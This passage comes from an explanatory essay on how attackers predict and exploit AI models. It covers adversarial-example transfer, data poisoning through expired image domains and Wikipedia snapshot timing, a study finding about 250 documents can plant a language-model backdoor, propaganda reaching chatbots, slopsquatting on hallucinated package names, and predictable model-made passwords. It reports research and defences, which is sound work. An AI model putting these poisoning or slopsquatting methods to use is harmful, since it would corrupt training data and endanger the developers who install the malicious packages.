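Attackers did better when they guessed the wrong type of model. Katzir and Elovici tried the digit attacks on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An average example fooled 74% of them, even though the surrogate was still a neural network and so resembled these targets less. The forests were probably easier to fool, which fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that success depends heavily on how vulnerable the target is.

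Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is much less dangerous than other researchers believed, because many attackers can't risk failing. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system wouldn't accept even a 20% chance of detection. But this argument doesn't apply to attackers who lose little when they fail. A spammer who sends a million messages would be happy if 8% of them arrived.

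The experiments may also understate what a well-informed attacker could do. Katzir and Elovici used adversarial examples very close to the surrogate's boundary between classes. Demontis and colleagues instead push each input as far across the boundary as the permitted change allows, because such examples are more likely to transfer. An attacker who did this with the same knowledge would probably have exceeded 8% and 36%.

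### Small changes and hardened models

More recent work has found that success rates depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate how often attacks transfer between models. These tests let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range. A change that large can damage the picture, so many models may fail on it even if they have no weakness in common.

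They ran seven attacks on an ordinary surrogate that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, and then tested the resulting images on three ordinary models with other designs. At 16/255, the best attack fooled the targets 71.9% of the time. At 4/255, it fooled them only 14.3% of the time, though it still fooled the surrogate 96.4% of the time. When the target also had to give a particular wrong answer, the best attack succeeded 11.7% of the time at 16/255 and almost never at 4/255. Forecasts from a surrogate are therefore much less reliable when the attacker has to stay inconspicuous or wants a specific result.

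Success also depends on whether the developers have hardened the models. The most common method is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it relies less on fragile features. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that hardened models make better surrogates. They prepared attacks on ordinary and hardened versions of four small model designs, then tried the attacks on both versions of eight larger designs.

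Fenaux and colleagues ran a larger comparison with nine attacks and 181 models. They found that attackers do best when the surrogate and the target are either both ordinary or both hardened. The table shows how many ImageNet pictures the targets got wrong in each study. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over all nine attacks, and their hardened surrogate is the moderately robust one.

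| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues, changes up to 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67% | 57% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 73% | 32% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 52% | 30% |
| Hardened | Hardened | 87% | 33% |

With no attack, Fenaux and colleagues' ordinary targets got 24% of the pictures wrong and their hardened ones 28%, so the attack did not cause most of the errors in the bottom two rows of their column. Their best attacks did more damage. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best attack from a hardened surrogate added 17 percentage points to the error rate of hardened targets, while the best from an ordinary surrogate added less than 5.

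Both studies found that a hardened surrogate works better against a hardened target, but their results for ordinary targets conflict. The size of the change probably explains much of the difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that with a change of 16/255, a simple attack fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time when prepared on a hardened surrogate and 6.2% of the time when prepared on an ordinary one. But at 4/255, an attack prepared on a hardened surrogate fooled an ordinary model of the same design only 5.6% of the time. Awad and colleagues' result for ordinary targets may therefore not hold for small changes.

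Hardening still protects a model, but the weaknesses that remain are more predictable. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 4/255, a simple attack with full knowledge of an ordinary model fooled it every time, but only 2.8% of the attacks transferred to other ordinary models. With full knowledge of a hardened model, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time on average, and 5.8% of the attacks transferred to other hardened models. Hardened models respond mainly to the parts of a picture that show the object, so an attacker has fewer parts to target, and different models tend to share them.

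Hardening can even make a target more vulnerable when the attacker's classes differ from the target's. When Richards and colleagues hardened both models in a pair, the target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than in an ordinary pair, and the loss was larger when the models shared fewer classes. They suggest that hardening had prepared the target only for attacks like those used in its training. An attacker who knows the training data therefore also benefits from knowing how the developers trained the model on it.

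### Shared components and base models

A surrogate can also share parts with the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested defences that clean up a picture before passing it to a classifier. The surrogate and the targets used different cleaning methods but the same classifier. Attacks with pixel changes of up to 4/255 transferred 80.4% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to similarities between the cleaning methods, because attacks prepared on weak methods transferred poorly to strong ones. But the attacker also had the target's classifier, and an attacker without it might do much worse.

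Many companies build a language model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses of the public model carry over to the fine-tuned one.

### Copying behaviour without the data

An attacker who can't get the training data may be able to copy the model's behaviour through distillation, which means sending the model many inputs, recording its outputs and training another model to reproduce them. To distil the toy spam filter, an attacker would send it their own messages, note which ones reached the inbox, and train a new filter with these verdicts as labels. They would not need the provider's million messages or a way to recover them from the filter. Even so, as Richards and colleagues point out, labels obtained this way carry some information about the target's whole training set, because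 the target's answers depend on it.

An attacker learns more from a spam filter that reports a probability as well as a verdict. The verdict "spam" shows only which side of the boundary a message is on. If the filter also reports that the message is 51% likely to be spam, the attacker learns that it is close to the boundary and that a small change might be enough to get it past the filter.

Distillation doesn't guarantee that the copy will share the original's weaknesses. Demontis and colleagues note that two models can give the same answer to every input the attacker sent and still have different gradients, which means they respond differently to small changes in those inputs. But a closer copy seems to help. Katzir and Elovici describe earlier research in which attacks transferred more often after researchers brought the two models' decision boundaries closer together.

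Companies also use distillation to build products, often by distilling their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The accusation concerns competition rather than attacks, and it doesn't establish how closely the mistakes of DeepSeek's models match those of OpenAI's.

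## Anticipating what will be collected as training data

A surrogate model helps an attacker find mistakes the target already makes. An attacker can also cause new mistakes through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. In the toy spam filter example, a spammer could open accounts with the email provider and mark messages containing "winner" as legitimate. The next time the provider trained the filter, the word would get a lower weight.

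This spammer has to predict how the provider gathers data, not how the filter will treat a particular message. To attack a model that learns from web pages, an attacker has to know which pages the developer will collect, and sometimes when. Much of this information is public. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM among the models whose web data build on it.

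### Web addresses that change hands

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do this in practice.

The first attack exploits how people share large image collections. Because of storage costs and copyright, maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption for each picture. Anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a stranger can buy one and put a different picture at the listed address. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the collection, because every later download will include the new picture.

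Carlini and colleagues examined ten such collections in 2022. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% of the pictures in any of them, and $60 a year was enough to control 0.01%. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, 0.01% is about 40,000. Older collections had more expired domains, but even a new one, COYO-700M, already had some on the day it came out, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses.

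The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests that arrived. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted 60% of the time. They checked two of the collections for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack and found none.

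### Edits timed to precede a snapshot

The second attack depends on timing a false edit to Wikipedia. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably disappear before anyone collects it. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers developers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a false edit is present when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

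In 2022, a program started a new snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published live statistics on its progress. An attacker could therefore expect the program to reach an article about as long after the start as it had in the previous snapshot. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues' forecasts were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about another half hour.

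An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, because an earlier edit gives editors time to undo it and a later one misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, with the best timing, false edits would get into the snapshot's copies of at least 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. The researchers made no edits themselves. Their estimates ignore bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably reach fewer articles.

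### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

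They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. A backdoor lets the attacker predict behaviour that the developer can't, because ordinary tests don't include the trigger.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean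 text they are trained on.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning result is less useful to an outside attacker because, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, people posting on the web can't reach the data used in the later stages of training.

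The evidence for the figure of 250 is limited to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, with the attacker's documents already in the training data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, however, needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows, because the damage depends on the share of the data that is corrupt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of their training data was corrupt. The damage was roughly Cε^a, where C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained.

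### Posting everywhere instead of predicting

An attacker who can't predict which pages a developer will use can post on many pages and expect some of the posts to end up in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for comments on public web pages. The study used stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real sites.

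About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced a comment with their own text, the text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got this far also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. The true number may be higher, because some sites block automated comments and other developers' filters may be stricter than the set Graf and colleagues tested.

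Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues had planted, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions survived.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their results suggest that the absolute amount of poison matters for opinions too. The 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens when they made up 0.01% of its data, and the 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 at 0.001%. The preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger.

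These effects mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In the largest model, the highest dose raised the preference by 19.0 points before this step and only 2.6 points after it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. An attacker can thus get text into the training data and still have little influence on the finished chatbot.

### Propaganda and chatbots

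The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

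Such articles can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may include them in training data, where they affect the model's parameters and the developer can't easily remove their influence. Or the chatbot may search the web when a user asks a question and base its answer on what it finds. For the search route, the propagandist has to anticipate what users will ask and what the search will return. This route can work within days of publication, but the operator can also stop it quickly by excluding the site from searches.

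Sadeghi and Blachez, of the company NewsGuard, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to the news site The Decoder. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating them from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

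Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. If the network had influenced the models more broadly, the researchers would have expected citations on widely covered topics too. But they acknowledge that a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no one else covers, so this doesn't rule out manipulation. A model could also learn a claim in training and repeat it without citing anything.

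Later audits also report very different figures, partly because they used different kinds of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used a larger automated audit and found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

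The sources an assistant cites also depend on the language of the question. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) covers 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how the assistants search, and the citations didn't become more common as the election approached. An answer that cites a source doesn't necessarily endorse it.

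Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide evidence that state media affect models through training. They compared the Chinese part of a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from these articles, so the models had probably been trained on them.

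To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, since the government wrote the articles for people. A government that wanted to influence models deliberately could do so in the same way.

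### Defences that work when the schedule is public

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image collections about the expired domains and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and making a different file with the same code is practically impossible. The program that downloads the collection recomputes each picture's hash and discards any picture that doesn't match, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the hashes or the date of the download. Six collections now publish hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program.

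The check also discards pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A looser check would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a picture to pass it. Neither check helps if a picture was already malicious when the maintainer recorded its hash.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day and including any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would leave about a fifth as many bad edits as a five-minute wait. The delay works even if the attacker knows the exact timetable, because every edit is open to review for at least a day. It works less well for articles that few people watch, and Common Crawl has no editors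 to review its content.

The other suggestion was to copy the articles in random order, which makes the timing harder to predict. If a false edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and a snapshot takes 24, the edit has roughly a 10% chance of being present when the program reaches the article. Wikimedia could announce that the order is random, as long as outsiders can't predict the order itself. Keeping the start date secret would also make timing harder, but only until someone found it out or saw the snapshot begin. Neither measure would stop an attacker who restores the edit each time an editor removes it, or one who owns an expired domain and can leave a malicious picture there for years. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either suggestion.

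Developers can also check a text's provenance, or where it came from, which doesn't depend on hiding the schedule either. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new comments. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filter Russian state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a Latvian regulator's list of domains linked to Russian state media and describes further filtering of Russian text by topic.

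A list of domains misses text that other sites have copied. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news domain. Carlini and colleagues mention another option, trusting material only if it appears on many different websites, but widely copied propaganda would pass that test.

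## Anticipating the words a language model will produce

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still prepare for what the model will write. For example, if a coding assistant often recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a package under that name and wait for someone to install it.

The program running a model draws each token at random, but adversaries can still predict some outputs because training puts most of the probability on a few continuations, and sometimes nearly all of it on one. If a name is five tokens long and each token has a 95% chance of following the ones before it, the model will write the whole name 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. Long texts are much harder to predict word for word, as in the Feynman experiment, so attackers do best with short outputs, such as names, web addresses and passwords.

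### How similar models' answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. A score near 1 means two answers have very similar meanings. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on each other's output, but companies don't publish enough detail to check this.

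*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the repetition. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a style, so they typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

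Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People often make the same comparison, but Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's. An attacker who guessed a river every time would have been right about four times in five across the 15 models, without needing to know which model was answering or how its answers compared with people's.

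The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests to ask for something unexpected, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

Predicting exact words is harder than predicting ideas. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 18 models. On its scale, 0 means two models' answers are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 means they are as alike as two answers from the same model. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.34 on one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, new releases became more consistent with themselves but, on most measures, less like other companies' models. An attacker who needs an exact phrase should therefore do better by studying the model the victim uses.

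### Hallucinated package names

Programmers build software partly from packages that other people have written. They download these from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a user's first upload.

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that aren't in any registry. To exploit this, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, looks up the packages it recommends, and publishes malicious code under one of the missing names. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the attacker's package. The attacker never has to contact the programmer or tamper with the model. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) is by one of the two people who coined the word in April 2025.

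The attack depends on how often models hallucinate package names and whether they repeat the same ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured both in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models produced 205,474 different hallucinated names.

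Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had led to a hallucinated name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by repeating the question. But the reruns used identical prompts, and a real programmer would word the question differently, so the attacker's success rate would probably be lower.

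The persistent names result from more than chance in sampling. When Spracklen and colleagues stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens, the hallucination rate rose slightly, so for many of these questions the nonexistent package must be among the model's most likely answers.

In that study, 81% of the hallucinated names were each produced by only one model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) looked for names that several newer models share. Churilov gave five models the same prompts in April 2026 and checked the results against the live registries in November.

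| Model | Share of package mentions that were hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was not much worse than the rest, unlike the open models in the earlier study. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages their code needed, while Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. Churilov also didn't test smaller open models, which many people still use.

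All five models hallucinated the same 104 package names. These were 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but 42% of all mentions of hallucinated packages. An attacker with a short list of names could therefore exploit many of these hallucinations without knowing which model a victim uses. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees.

The registries block some of these names. On an earlier list of 127 shared names, outsiders could register only 53. Churilov suggests that models produce the same names because they learn from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name, and because they apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them.

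### Evidence of harm

Researchers have shown that software will fetch hallucinated packages. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered the package name "react-codeshift", which AI coding agents had made up by blending two real names and had repeatedly written into code. Within weeks, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had downloaded the package, according to 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese news article. Eriksen was running an experiment, so the case shows the danger but is not an example of an attack. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes another demonstration, in which researchers used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

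Churilov found that other people had registered 25 of these 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. One of the packages contained malware and another was an openly declared reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, so their owners could be attackers, researchers or defenders.

Churilov had also published the list of shared names by accident, and it stayed online for six months. In that time, someone registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

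The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed. Those packages were older than the tests, and their makers may have chosen the names without consulting a model. The same doubt applies to an attack in August 2026, when criminals uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm in 48 hours. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, points out that the names resemble AI hallucinations, but the resemblance doesn't establish that they came from a model or that a model recommended them to anyone.

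The closest thing to a victim in these reports is an engineer at the software company Softjourn. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports second-hand that a coding agent recommended a hallucinated package that an attacker had already registered. The engineer checked it by hand, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it. Attackers have therefore started to use hallucinated names, but none of these reports identifies anyone who suffered a loss as a result.

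### Hallucinated web addresses

Models also hallucinate web addresses, and anyone can buy an unregistered domain and put a fake login page on it. *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models* (Alger, July 2025) reports a test by the security company Netcraft in which models asked how to log in to various services gave the correct address only two-thirds of the time. Many of the wrong answers pointed to unregistered or inactive domains. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* reports that simple questions were enough to produce these errors, and mentions a real case in which the AI search engine Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo site.

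Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test in July 2026. It gave two small models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses, about 37% of which were dead. Unit 42 says that these dead addresses contained about 250,000 domains that anyone could register. By its own count, however, only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,000, had an unregistered main domain, so they can contain at most about 87,000 such domains.

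The team monitored the unregistered domains to see who would buy them. On 8 March 2026, both models produced a domain resembling a postal service's online shop. An attacker registered it 23 days later and used it to steal customers' payment details. In another case, an attacker waited 51 days and then used the domain to spread a malicious Android app.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers and models come up with the same domains in the same way. In the first case, the attacker had left a folder from an AI coding assistant among the site's files, which is evidence that AI helped build the site but not that it supplied the name. A person who wanted to impersonate a bank could easily think of adding "business" to its name. One attacker registered such a domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Some matches are also likely by chance because the list is so long, and Unit 42 doesn't report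 how often attackers registered similar domains that the models hadn't produced. It also doesn't report any victims whom a model sent to one of these sites.

The forecasts can still help defenders, whatever method the attackers used. Unit 42 noticed the fake shop on the day its domain was registered, before ordinary security filters had any record of it.

### Checking and reserving names

The most direct remedy for hallucinated packages is to make models invent fewer of them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested several methods on eight models. With no defence, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named didn't exist. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, cut this to 11.5%. Some methods that change how the model chooses tokens raised the rate, one of them to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026)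 describes a system that aims to eliminate hallucinated names by monitoring the model's output during generation.

A programmer or coding agent can also look up each package name before installing it, but once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds the attacker's package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 recommendations that an automated detector had flagged as hallucinated, and about half named packages that already existed on PyPI. The detector had flagged these for suspicious details such as a sparse description, so some may have been harmless.

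A model can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is "tabula-py", while "tabula" is an unrelated program that its author last updated in 2012.

A company is better protected if its computers install only packages that someone has reviewed and put on a list. This blocks a package that an attacker registered yesterday. The attacker gains nothing by reading the list or predicting the model's recommendations perfectly, unless they can get a malicious package approved. However, programmers have to wait for someone to review each new package.

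Defenders can also find the names by prompting the models, as an attacker would, and then register those names first or ask the registries to block them. The registries' own logs of failed requests show which missing packages people try to install. Blocking Churilov's 104 shared names would take little effort and cover a large share of the recommendations in that study, but it would leave the thousands of rarer names, and new models may add more. Unit 42's list is too long for anyone to buy every domain, so the team watches for new registrations instead.

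### Passwords and entropy

Some people ask chatbots for passwords, and coding agents sometimes write passwords into software without telling the programmer. *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 study by the security company Irregular, tested how easy these passwords are to guess. It gave several models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, in separate conversations.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v", and almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's began with "K" or "k". The passwords looked strong, mixing letters, digits and symbols, and popular password checkers rated one of Claude's as excellent. These checkers assess each password on its own, so they don't detect that the model keeps producing similar ones.

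Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a flip of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits. A choice among N equally likely outcomes has log₂ N bits, so guessing a random password with H bits of entropy takes at most 2ᴴ guesses.

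A character chosen uniformly at random from 70 letters, digits and symbols has log₂ 70 ≈ 6.13 bits of entropy. A password of 16 such characters has 16 × 6.13 ≈ 98 bits, which means there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible passwords. A computer that makes a billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords from how often each character appeared in each position. The first character was "G" more than half the time and had only 2.08 bits of entropy. All 16 characters together had about 27 bits, or about 134 million (2²⁷) guesses. The same computer would try them all in less than a fifth of a second.

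Irregular could read some of GPT-5.2's probabilities directly. A 20-character password generated by the model had about 20 bits of entropy, or about a million guesses, compared with more than 120 bits for a random password. One of its characters had a probability of 99.7%.

Even these estimates make the passwords look safer than they are, because an attacker will try the most likely ones first. Claude's most common password made up 36% of the sample, so an attacker who knew that a password came from this prompt and model would have about a one-in-three chance of guessing it on the first try. Many websites block users after a few wrong attempts, which would stop an attacker who needed many guesses, but wouldn't help if the first guess was right.

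Irregular searched GitHub for typical fragments of these passwords and found dozens of examples, including in test code and setup instructions. Some of those passwords may protect nothing important, and the study doesn't report any break-ins.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature made Claude's passwords less repetitive but did not stop the repetition. Irregular ran its main tests at a temperature of 0.7 and also tried Claude at 0 and at 1.0, the highest setting Anthropic allows. The most common password appeared in all ten attempts at 0 and in two of ten at 1.0.

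Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are but not their order, so the most likely token remains the most likely. A very high temperature would make the 70 password characters almost equally likely, but it would do the same for the tens of thousands of other tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the output would no longer be a password.

Higher temperatures also cause more errors in package names and web addresses. Spracklen and colleagues found that hallucinations rose slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1 and sharply after that. At a temperature of 2, the maximum, 31.8% of the packages GPT-3.5 named didn't exist. At the highest settings, open models named more hallucinated packages than real ones. In Unit 42's test, 35% of addresses led nowhere at a temperature of 0.1, 33% at 0.7 and 43% at 1.5.

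A lower temperature usually means fewer hallucinated packages, but the remaining ones are easier to predict. At a higher temperature, the extra errors may be spread over more names, which would make each name less useful to an attacker, but users would get more wrong answers. The fake postal shop's domain appeared at all three of Unit 42's temperature settings.

A package recommendation has a right answer, so the model should give it every time, and it doesn't matter if an attacker can predict it. But a password has to be unpredictable, so it should come from a program designed to produce unpredictable output. Password managers include one, and coding agents can run one with a single command. An attacker who knows how such a program works still can't guess its output, as long as its seed stays secret.

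Agents don't always use these programs. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular therefore advises developers to add technical controls that block or replace passwords written by the model, rather than rely on instructions alone.

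## Anticipating the choices an AI agent will make

An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions for its user, such as buying a product or negotiating a price. An agent often has only a few options, so an adversary predicting its choice has far fewer possibilities to consider than someone guessing a password.

If rivals can profit from knowing an agent's next move, the agent may need a mixed strategy. Language models look well suited to this, since the program running them already draws each token at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether they can play a mixed strategy.

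### A game with a tempting prize

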